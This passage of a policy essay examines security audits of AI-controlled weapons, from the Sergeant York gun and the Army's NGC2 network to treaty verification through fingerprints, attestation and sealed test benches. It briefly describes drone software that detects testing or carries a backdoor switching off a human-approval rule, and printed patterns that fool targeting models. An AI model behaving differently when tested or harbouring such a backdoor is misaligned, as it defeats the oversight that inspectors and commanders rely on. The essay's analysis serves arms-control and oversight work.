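The panel could name weapons and explain their flaws partly because these were safety flaws. An enemy gains little from knowing that a warhead might explode if a crane drops it, since the enemy doesn't control the crane. But an enemy who learns how to make a drone miss can use that knowledge in the next battle, so a panel on AI-controlled weapons would have to leave out more. It could still name the drone, report how often attacks succeeded and say whether the army had fixed the flaw, while keeping the printed pattern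 secret.

The history of the SRAM-A suggests that publicity can matter more than a secret warning. In 1974, engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory formally warned the government about older weapons, including this missile, but it stayed on alert bombers for another 16 years. In the spring of 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress their concerns, and the *Washington Post* reported them. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers that June, six months before the panel published its report. The Cold War was also ending, which made the missiles easier to give up.

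The panel's own influence is harder to isolate. When Congress restricted nuclear testing in 1992, it allowed a few tests for adding safety features to warheads, but the United States never carried them out. The government did not redesign the W88 to use insensitive explosive, and the Navy still deploys that warhead.

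## Whether findings make a government hold back its own weapons

The United States took the SRAM-A missile off its alert bombers but still deploys the W88 warhead, though outside physicists criticised both. A government that learns of a serious flaw in its own weapon has five main options:

- repair the flaw and carry on
- limit the weapon's use, for example by keeping a drone away from towns
- delay the weapon until it has a repair or more test results
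- cancel the weapon
- accept the risk and field the weapon anyway

The US Army accepted the risk with WIN-T, a battlefield network it began fielding in 2004. According to Fortune (2016), the Pentagon's test office warned in 2015 that the network's second version, though improved, still had security flaws that could endanger other defence systems. IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that the Army had deployed it to 11 combat brigades. An Army spokesman called better protection "an ongoing effort".

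A government is likely to hold a weapon back when the officials in charge believe the finding, repair is costly or impossible, and waiting seems safer than fielding the weapon as it is. The first condition is not met if officials dismiss the test results as unrealistic.

Waiting for a fix often seems more dangerous than using a flawed weapon. One Ukrainian company's vision module reportedly raised a brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. Suppose testers found a printed pattern that cut the rate to 40%. That would still be twice the rate without the module, so the brigade's commander would probably keep using it. But if the pattern steered drones towards the brigade's own trucks, flying without the module might be safer.

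### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed guns on a tank chassis, meant to protect American troops from Soviet helicopters and other aircraft. The Army wanted it quickly and began production before testing it in realistic conditions. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Pentagon rejected GAO's earlier calls for caution, replying that the technical risks didn't justify a delay. The contract tied production orders to calendar dates instead of test results, and officials didn't learn how the gun would perform in battle until the fourth year of production.

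In September 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger deferred further production of the gun until the Army had done more tests. According to Time, Congress then agreed to release money for it only if Weinberger certified that it met its contract specifications. In tests completed in 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant. One of these concerned survival against certain countermeasures, which was the closest thing in these tests to a security flaw.

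The Army concluded from the realistic trials that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace, but the Pentagon's new operational test office found it only marginally better than other available air defences, and ineffective at its job. Weinberger sided with the test office and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, when the Army had received 64 of the planned 614 guns.

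Weinberger judged that all three conditions were met. He believed the test office, and he said the possible improvements were marginal and "not worth the additional cost", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). Waiting was tolerable because existing weapons were nearly as good.

Politics also played a part. A congressional aide told Time that cancelling the gun was vital to Weinberger's standing in Congress. The Army had wanted to spend another $200 million to finish 263 guns, about the expected cost of stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986).

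The result also depended on which enemy the testers imitated. Pilots playing Soviet forces could hover up to six kilometres from their targets. According to Stars and Stripes (1985), the Army objected that real pilots couldn't hit anything from that distance among Europe's hills and clouds, but Pentagon officials overruled the Army. Some programme officials later made a similar objection to GAO about security testers who started with inside information.

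The Sergeant York's cancellation is weak evidence that security findings lead to restraint. Cancellations at the production stage are rare. According to Washington Monthly (1984), the Pentagon had not made one since the Cheyenne helicopter 15 years earlier. Security flaws are also harder to see than the gun's inability to hit helicopters, because a drone with such a flaw may work well until an enemy exploits it.

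A year after Weinberger cancelled the gun, the Army was planning to use a mix of missiles and guns to do the same job, with contracts expected to exceed $1 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

### The 2025 Army memo

A more recent case, the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), does concern security. NGC2 is a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and weapons, and runs AI models for commanders. Like Maven, it doesn't fire weapons but can influence what others attack. In 2025, the defence technology company Anduril won a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

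On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported it first (Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Reuters also saw it, and Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, gives its main findings:

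- Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Chiulli wrote in the memo that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

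Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that developers had fixed many of the flaws within days or weeks. He said he thought only one application still had some. No outside check of those repairs appears to be public.

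The memo doesn't seem to have slowed the programme. Officials said a test on 15 September went ahead "without delay", according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

Congress applied some pressure through the final 2026 defence act, which withheld half of that year's NGC2 money until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. Lawmakers also wanted the National Security Agency to certify the network's encryption, The Washington Times (2025) reported. But the memo was not the original reason for withholding the money, because Garbarino's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* had proposed the same limit in a draft dated 28 August, eight days before Chiulli signed the memo.

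The programme then grew quickly. In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer that the whole network would share (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). In July, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale". In September, the first corps began receiving the basic communications and computing equipment (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

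By mid-October, Anduril had a further contract worth up to $1.8 billion. The general whose corps was next in line said the pace of the rollout depended on available resources (Ceder (2026), *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) criticised the Army for lacking a detailed schedule and a long-term cost estimate, but did not recommend slowing the rollout for security reasons. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

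The Army did change its security practices. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans every application's code and reviews its risks before admitting it to the network. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and quarantined it. Army leaders told Axios that security had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

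The NGC2 case met only the first condition for restraint. Officials accepted that the flaws were real, but repairs were quick and the Army's leaders thought it was dangerous to wait. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

It also helped that the system was still a prototype, since repairs usually cost more later. In the 1980s, GAO found that F/A-18 aircraft had needed expensive retrofits because problems emerged in operational tests after production had started.

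### The case for a moratorium

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants those who field military AI to bear the burden of proof. It argues that engineers can judge a system's safety only for a particular use and against an agreed threshold of risk. Governments have set no such thresholds for military AI, and corporate and military secrecy prevents independent assessment. The institute sees no evidence that these systems are reliable enough for life-or-death uses, or that anyone can secure them against new kinds of attack. It therefore argues for a moratorium until someone provides that evidence.

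In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the institute's researchers Khlaaf and Myers West defend risk thresholds with an example from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people. He thought engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. The United States developed such standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West argue that competition with China is no reason to abandon them.

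Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It argues that the laws of war require attackers to anticipate what their weapons will do, and that tests show only part of how AI behaves. Withdrawing a bad system later would not be enough, because the army would already have used it to attack people without knowing what it would do.

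A strict reliability threshold for lifting a moratorium could turn it into a ban. If a government required a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 flights without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a drone met it. At ten flights a day, that would take more than eight years, and with weekly retraining the model would be replaced over 400 times in that period. Supporters of the moratorium could reply that the same calculation shows how little anyone knows about the reliability of drones already in use.

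A moratorium would also leave soldiers with older weapons, which might be less accurate and kill more civilians. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons but prefers rigorous testing to an outright ban because AI has so many civilian uses. The case for a moratorium seems strongest for drones that choose their own targets near civilians and that nobody can call back, and weaker for drones that only follow a target that a pilot has selected.

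### The case for testing in order to field

Defence officials generally treat testing as part of building a weapon. On this view, soldiers need the weapon, and early tests let developers find flaws while they are cheap to fix, repair them and test again. Modern software keeps changing, so an army that waited for a finished product would never field one. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told Axios that the system was "ready but not done" and never would be. He said that taking it apart for security scans "would take forever".

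This approach can also encourage honesty, because managers would have a reason to keep testers away or ask for vaguer reports if every bad finding stopped their programme. Publicity already gives companies such a reason, since Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day Reuters reported the Army memo.

But repairing faults as they are found works only if someone is prepared to stop the programme when the repairs fail. Managers who treat every finding as a repair job may never ask whether the weapon is unfit. GAO found that the Sergeant York's tight schedule and small circle of overseers had created "an atmosphere of unwarranted optimism" about fixing the gun. Programmes face similar pressure today, because the Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy makes speed of delivery its organising principle and fast-track programmes often escape the test office's oversight.

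### When a passed test makes a bad weapon respectable

A security audit examines whether an enemy can stop a weapon from doing what its owner wants, but not whether that use is acceptable. If Russian engineers fixed every flaw in the V2U, it would be more secure, and the people it attacks would be worse off. Critics therefore worry that passing an audit can legitimise a weapon whose use is objectionable however secure it is.

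Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" from older fields and loosened their meaning, so that a system can have "a veneer of safety" without meeting any established threshold. Human Rights Watch similarly warns that diplomatic talk of "responsibility" can obscure the duties states already have under international law.

Defenders of audits can reply that leaving a weapon insecure doesn't make its use more acceptable, and that an enemy who hijacks it may kill people neither side meant to attack. An auditor can also state prominently that the audit did not examine whether the weapon's use was lawful or right, though this may not help much if officials quote only the favourable result.

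Nobody appears to have measured whether audits make legislators or the public more willing to accept a weapon. The risk that they do is plausible enough to justify keeping the security audit separate from the legal and ethical reviews, so that passing one can't substitute for passing the others, but it is a weaker reason for leaving a weapon untested.

### Repair or restraint

When an audit finds a repairable flaw, officials have a reason to repair the weapon and can then field it with more confidence. Better audits could therefore speed up deployment, which is the main difficulty for anyone who hopes they will restrain governments. Four weeks after the NGC2 memo, Garciga told Reuters that the Army might soon grant Palantir's cloud service a "continuous authority to operate", which would allow faster software updates.

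Some of the problems an audit finds are much harder to fix than others. No public record tracks what governments do after each kind of finding, so the likely responses below are judgements.

| Finding | Possible repair | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Default password on the update server | Change the password | Repair within hours |
| Users can open files they have no clearance for | Add access controls | Repair, perhaps after a short delay |
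| The drone's hardware cannot check who sent an update | Replace the computer in every drone | Costly refit, or acceptance of the risk |
| One printed pattern fools the model | Retrain the model on that pattern | Repair and field |
| New patterns still fool the model after each retraining | No known general defence | Limits on use, or acceptance of the risk |
| Nobody recorded where the training data came from | Train a new model on documented data | Long delay, or acceptance of the risk |

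An auditor can attack the model again after each repair to tell whether the problem is one pattern or a whole class of patterns. If the army retrains the model five times and testers find a new pattern each time, the army can't plausibly claim to have fixed the flaw.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a failure that can happen without an attack. Developers who train a weapon on many kinds of landscape, but tune and validate it only in temperate parts of Europe, could make it perform worse in the tropics without noticing.

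Limits on use are probably the most realistic restraint for flaws like these. An army could confine the drone to the kinds of terrain where testers had tried it, or require a pilot to confirm every target. Officials may accept these limits more readily than cancellation because the army keeps the weapon. But someone has to enforce the limits, and some weapons can't operate under them. For example, a pilot can't confirm targets for a V2U that has no modem.

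### What rivalry does to the decision

Rivalry mainly affects whether a government thinks waiting is safer than fielding a weapon. It may worry more about falling behind than about a flaw its enemy hasn't yet exploited. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that uncertainty can lead policymakers to overestimate AI weapons, because they are afraid of investing too little. Governments also can't count on their rivals to wait. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at an international summit on military AI in Spain.

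But rivalry can also be a reason to hold back. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that rushing insecure AI into military systems could weaken the United States by giving its adversaries flaws to exploit. Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York during the Cold War because the tests showed it couldn't meet the growing Soviet threat.

The kind of flaw an auditor finds may therefore matter as much as its severity. If the enemy could turn a drone against the army's own troops, officials have a military reason to keep it out of service. If the drone confuses buses with military trucks, their reasons are mainly legal and moral, and a government at war may give those less weight.

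Findings that a weapon endangers civilians probably need backing from someone outside the army who controls funding before a government will hold the weapon back. Congress made the Sergeant York's funding depend on whether the gun met its specifications. For NGC2, Congress mainly asked the Army to report on its plans.

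## Whether audits can support arms control between states

A government may keep a flawed weapon because it fears a rival, but it might give the weapon up if the rival accepted the same limit. Each side would then need to check that the other was keeping its word. Security auditors already examine a weapon's software, but they look for vulnerabilities, whereas a treaty inspector looks for breaches of the agreed limit.

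### Auditing a weapon and checking a treaty

A security audit examines whether an enemy can subvert a weapon, whereas treaty verification examines whether the weapon obeys a limit that states have agreed. Suppose two countries agree that a drone may attack only after a human has seen the target on a screen and approved it. A drone could obey this rule and still have a default password on its update server. A drone could also breach the agreement by choosing all its own targets, even if it rejected every unsigned update and resisted every printed pattern that auditors used to try to fool it.

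A state also has less reason to help a rival's inspectors than an army has to help auditors it commissioned. The army wants its auditors to find as many flaws as possible, while the state wants the inspectors to learn only that it is complying. An audit report would be among the most damaging documents to give a rival, because it lists ways to defeat the weapon.

Audits can still help by finding security weaknesses that make the approval rule unreliable, even if the drone's owner fully intends to follow it. If the rule exists only in software, anyone who can break into the update server might be able to remove it, including a third party who wants to start a war between the two countries.

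### Counting warheads through a closed canister

Verification works best when a banned weapon has a physical sign that its owner can't easily hide. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

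*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains how the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 inside its canister. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Warheads emit fast neutrons, which a detector outside the canister can pick up, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at two Soviet bases. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later inspections.

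From then on, American inspectors could visit a converted base and measure the outside of each canister while Soviet officers watched. If the reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

The margin could be generous because the difference was so large. If three warheads emitted about three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would read 200% above the SS-25 benchmark. The inspectors could therefore tell the missiles apart without taking precise measurements that might reveal how the Soviets built their warheads.

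According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The rest concerned missiles, launchers and bases, which are large and hard to replace, and a missile could not be turned into an SS-20 within hours of passing inspection.

### Why software is harder to check

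A drone that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and may differ only in a single setting. Hardware sometimes provides partial evidence. A V2U without a modem can't receive approval in flight, so an inspector who found one would know that it broke the approval rule. But a modem would show only that approval was possible, since the drone might still attack without waiting for it.

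*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly compares data centre inspections with nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguished a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

Software is also easy to copy. Under the INF Treaty, each side eliminated all its declared missiles within three years, and the other side's inspectors could check that it had. But a state that deleted a banned targeting model in front of inspectors could still keep a copy on a memory stick. The smaller versions of YOLOv5, the vision model that the V2U reportedly uses, fit in an email attachment.

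Finally, an owner can change software after the inspectors leave, or just before they arrive. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, and the host had nine hours to get the inspectors to the site. If reloading a drone's software takes five minutes, one technician could reload 108 drones in that time. More frequent inspections would help, but an army at war is unlikely to let its enemy into its depots.

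### When inspection costs more than the agreement is worth

Inspectors could learn much more if they had the drone's source code, model weights and flight logs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state would usually refuse to share them. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. The paper's model implies that if inspection revealed nothing the other side could exploit, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow enough access that any cheating was certain to be caught.

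Coe and Vaynman support this with several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and journalists could see under construction, but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Inspectors could have checked those forces, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain resisted inspection because it would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen.

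Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. Saddam feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An auditor might reasonably count an unexplained refusal of access against a company, but a refusal between hostile states is much weaker evidence of guilt.

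As a hypothetical example, suppose a state gains 30 by cheating and loses 60 if it is caught, because its rival rearms and other countries impose sanctions. If inspectors detect cheating with probability d, the state's expected gain from cheating is 30 − 60d. Cheating stops being worthwhile when d reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the state, but inspection reduces its security by 50d, because inspectors who are better at catching cheats also see more secrets. At d = 0.5 the loss is 25, so the state would refuse inspections. It would accept them only up to d = 0.4, where it could still expect to gain 6 by cheating.

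An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives inspectors an agreed type of answer while hiding the secret data behind it. The crude neutron measurement worked somewhat like one. If a barrier cut the security loss to 30d, the loss at d = 0.5 would be 15. That is less than the agreement is worth, so a deal would become possible. The table adds two variations.

| Situation | Detection that inspectors must provide | Security lost | Is a deal possible if the agreement is worth 20? |
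|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 0.5 | 25 | No |
| Inspection with an information barrier | 0.5 | 15 | Yes |
| Information barrier, but cheating gains 45 | 0.75 | 22.5 | No |
| Ordinary inspection, with intelligence already providing 0.2 | 0.3 | 15 | Yes |

The third row may be closest to the case of AI-controlled drones. A state that can reload banned software across its whole fleet overnight gains more from cheating than one that has to spend years building missiles, so even a good information barrier may not be enough.

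The fourth row is more hopeful. A state can learn about its enemy's drones from wreckage without the enemy's permission, as Ukraine did when it took apart the Russian V2Us it intercepted. But such wreckage is mostly available during a war, when an agreement is hardest to reach.

This arithmetic is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the inspected state's main worry is that its rival will use what it learns to attack or rearm. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but the model explains unusually well why the INF negotiators succeeded on their second attempt. The first round, from 1980 to 1983, stalled over an American proposal to allow inspections of almost any missile site at any time. American officials later decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth and radar technology. In the second round,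 the United States proposed access to only one missile factory, and a sensor that would identify banned missiles as they left the factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

A neutral inspector might avoid the trade-off by examining everything and reporting only whether the state had complied, but both states would have to trust the inspector not to leak. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams in Iraq, and an international office that held the AI model weights from several countries' weapons would be an attractive target for all of those countries' intelligence agencies.

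Better technology doesn't necessarily help either, because the small satellites and AI that make an agreement easier to monitor can also make espionage easier (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021). An article in War on the Rocks that applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI argues that a country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly of power may see no reason to accept limits, whereas some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other.

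### Four ways to check software

Most technical proposals for verifying AI agreements concern large models in data centres, not weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that states could become confident in each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI by combining six layers of evidence, but that this would first require more research and new infrastructure. Four ideas from this field could in principle apply to a drone.

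The simplest method is to check a fingerprint of the approved software. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An inspector could therefore confirm that a drone contained the approved file without reading it. A match would not show that the approved version obeys the approval rule, so the owner would have to trust someone with its secrets to examine that version at least once. The owner could also cheat by storing the approved file where the inspector will look and running a different one.

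Secure hardware can help inspectors check whether the program that runs matches the file on the disk. As the computer starts, a protected chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The inspector supplies a new random number each time, which the chip includes in what it signs so that the owner can't reuse an old result. This process, called attestation, provides evidence that a computer with that key started the approved software. An owner could defeat it by extracting the key, taking over the program after it has started, or hiding a second computer in the drone to do the targeting.

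*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger arrangement for data centres. Protected hardware would attest that an internationally approved program was checking all of an AI model's inputs and outputs, and the AI chips would not run without that attestation. The paper rates the idea as moderately feasible, within one to four years. Drones would be harder to protect from tampering. Inspectors can seal cabinets and install cameras in a data centre because it stays in one place, but an army keeps its drones in trucks and cellars near the front and has each one to itself for months.

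Both sides would also have to trust the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved research problem. The V2U's computer comes from Nvidia, an American company. Russia might suspect an American security chip of leaking Russian secrets, and the United States might suspect a Russian one of giving false answers.

The two states could instead build a sealed test bench together. They would plug a drone's computer into the bench, which would play it recorded scenes and turn on a green light if the computer never ordered an attack without approval. The owner's footage and model weights would stay hidden. A joint British and Norwegian project on nuclear disarmament, begun in 2007, developed a comparable device, designed to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without displaying the measurements. If each side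 fears that the other has tampered with the bench, they can build several copies and let the inspectors choose one at random to take apart.

A green light would show that one computer obeyed the approval rule in the scenes used in the bench test. The owner could cheat with software that detects when it is being tested. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. The drone could also have a backdoor that switches off the rule when the owner sends a secret signal.

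Monitoring computing power means counting advanced AI chips and tracking how much electricity large data centres use. It can show roughly how much computation a country can do, which would matter for a limit on very large models. It would reveal almost nothing about strike drones, because an engineer can retrain a small vision model on a single good graphics card. A state could also hide chips, rent computers abroad or describe a military training run as civilian. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to check what data went into a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests this method for keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models, but to use it on a drone's model, inspectors would need the secret battlefield footage it was trained on.

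Weekly retraining complicates all of these methods except the last. Each new version of the model has a new fingerprint, which the two states would have to approve. The army could avoid this by putting the approval rule in a small, separate program that never changes and sits between the model and the drone's attack controls. It could then retrain the model as often as it liked, while the inspectors fingerprinted and attested only the small program. Engineers might even be able to prove how such a small program behaves. The inspectors would still have to check that no hidden connection bypassed it.

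Inspecting the small program seems more promising than inspecting the model, and security auditors could contribute most there. They could attack a copy of the program, which would contain no targeting secrets, and tell both states whether they had gotten past it. But only very frequent inspections could show that an army had not replaced the program on thousands of drones.

### What states could share without a treaty

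States can also take smaller steps, called confidence-building measures, that don't require anyone to inspect a weapon. These measures reduce misunderstandings but can't prove that a rival is keeping to a limit.

An army could share its test methods and keep the results secret. It might publish how many flights a new model must pass, how many of those take place under jamming or deliberate attack, and how large a change to the model requires new tests. DARPA has published the schedule and scoring formula for its SABER programme but no results. Publishing the methods would do little to help rivals attack a particular drone, and smaller countries that buy drones could copy them.

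Governments could also declare each year whether they test their AI-controlled weapons against hackers, which office does the testing and whether that office can delay a weapon. Nobody could verify these statements. Coe and Vaynman assume that states will volunteer any information that works to their advantage. If that is right, voluntary statements will contain mostly good news. Asking every state the same questions would reduce this problem, because unanswered questions would be noticeable.

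An incident channel lets one government contact another quickly when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for avoiding naval incidents in 1972. Suppose a group of drones crosses a border and destroys a fuel depot. The government that owns the drones may have ordered the attack, the drones may have malfunctioned, or a third country may have hacked them. With a channel, the owner could say within minutes that it had not ordered the attack.

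If the owner of the drones blamed an attack on hackers, the other side would not have to believe it. A published audit that had already shown hackers could take over these drones would make the explanation more plausible, but it would also make the same excuse more plausible coming from an aggressor. The owner could make its claim more credible by handing over the flight logs and grounding the rest of its fleet, since an aggressor would be reluctant to stop using its drones in the middle of an attack.

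Rivals may benefit most from a shared awareness that others can subvert these weapons. They don't need secret reports for that, because the evidence from car and drone experiments and GAO's review of conventional weapons are public. A general who accepts that testers can't rule out a backdoor has a reason to keep autonomous drones away from a tense border, where one hijacked group could start a war. Each state can pull its drones back on its own, though it may worry less about doing so if it knows that its rival's generals have seen the same evidence.

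### Whether known flaws invite attack

The main objection to sharing any audit findings is that a known weakness invites attack. An army deters its enemies partly by convincing them that its weapons work. Suppose it relies on 200 drones to stop an armoured column, and stopping the column takes 100 hits. At a hit rate of 60%, the army can expect 120. If the enemy learns of a printed pattern that halves the hit rate, it can cut the expected hits to 60, too few to stop the column, and it has more reason to invade.

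The enemy would also have a reason to hurry, because the army might soon repair the flaw. If the army discovered the leak, it might be tempted to use its drones before the enemy could exploit the flaw. Either reaction would make a crisis more dangerous.

British officials made a version of this argument in the 1930s. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Coe and Vaynman report that officials also feared France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed what one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". A country that supplies drones to its allies could face the same problem if an audit showed that the drones were easy to fool.

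But secrecy can also make war more likely. An army that has never looked for flaws, or whose officials have hidden them from its leaders, may overestimate its drones and start a war it would otherwise avoid. The invader in the example probably relies on drones too, so evidence that such weapons are unreliable in general should make it more cautious about attacking. The objection is therefore a good reason not to give a rival the audit report on a particular weapon, at least before its owner has repaired the flaws. It is a much weaker reason not to share test methods or set up an incident channel, since neither would reveal what pattern to print.

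### Where the United Nations talks stand

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and makes decisions by consensus. The convention has no inspectors. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report setting out possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the report for not reflecting all the group's progress but calls it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

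The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do without a human operator intervening. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this definition could cover parts of a large network of sensors and computers merely because they might help select a target, and that people may not be able to say in advance which combination of parts counts as the weapon. This would be a serious problem for inspectors because a weapon whose parts change with the circumstances is hard to list, whereas the INF Treaty's inspectors worked from a list of declared missiles and bases. Inspectors would also need to find any software that let a drone attack without human intervention, even if its owner had switched that software off.

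Drafts by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) leave testing to the state that owns the weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December, would have states test their own weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review significant modifications. It encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It doesn't mention hacking and gives outsiders no role in testing.

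A later draft, from July 2026, called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for weapons whose behaviour is predictable, reliable and traceable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither addition involved verification, so even one of the strongest advocates of binding rules was not asking for outside testing, probably because the rules themselves were still in dispute.

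Support for some kind of agreement is broad. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites a 29 October resolution, which 163 countries voted for, as evidence of support for international controls on AI weapons. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft ready by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

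The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the experts two years to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Any state could also block a proposal for inspections under the consensus rule, so these talks are very unlikely to lead to outside testing by 2028.

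### The United States, China and Britain

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a US-China channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It could become useful for communicating about incidents if military officers on both sides had access to it and knew when to use it.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would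 work.

The word "involved" is too vague for an inspector to test. Humans programmed the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July, so they were involved even if it chose its exact target by itself. An inspector could test something more specific, such as whether a drone waits for a human to approve a target. The two governments would have to agree on what a human must decide, and when, before any of the technical methods could be useful.

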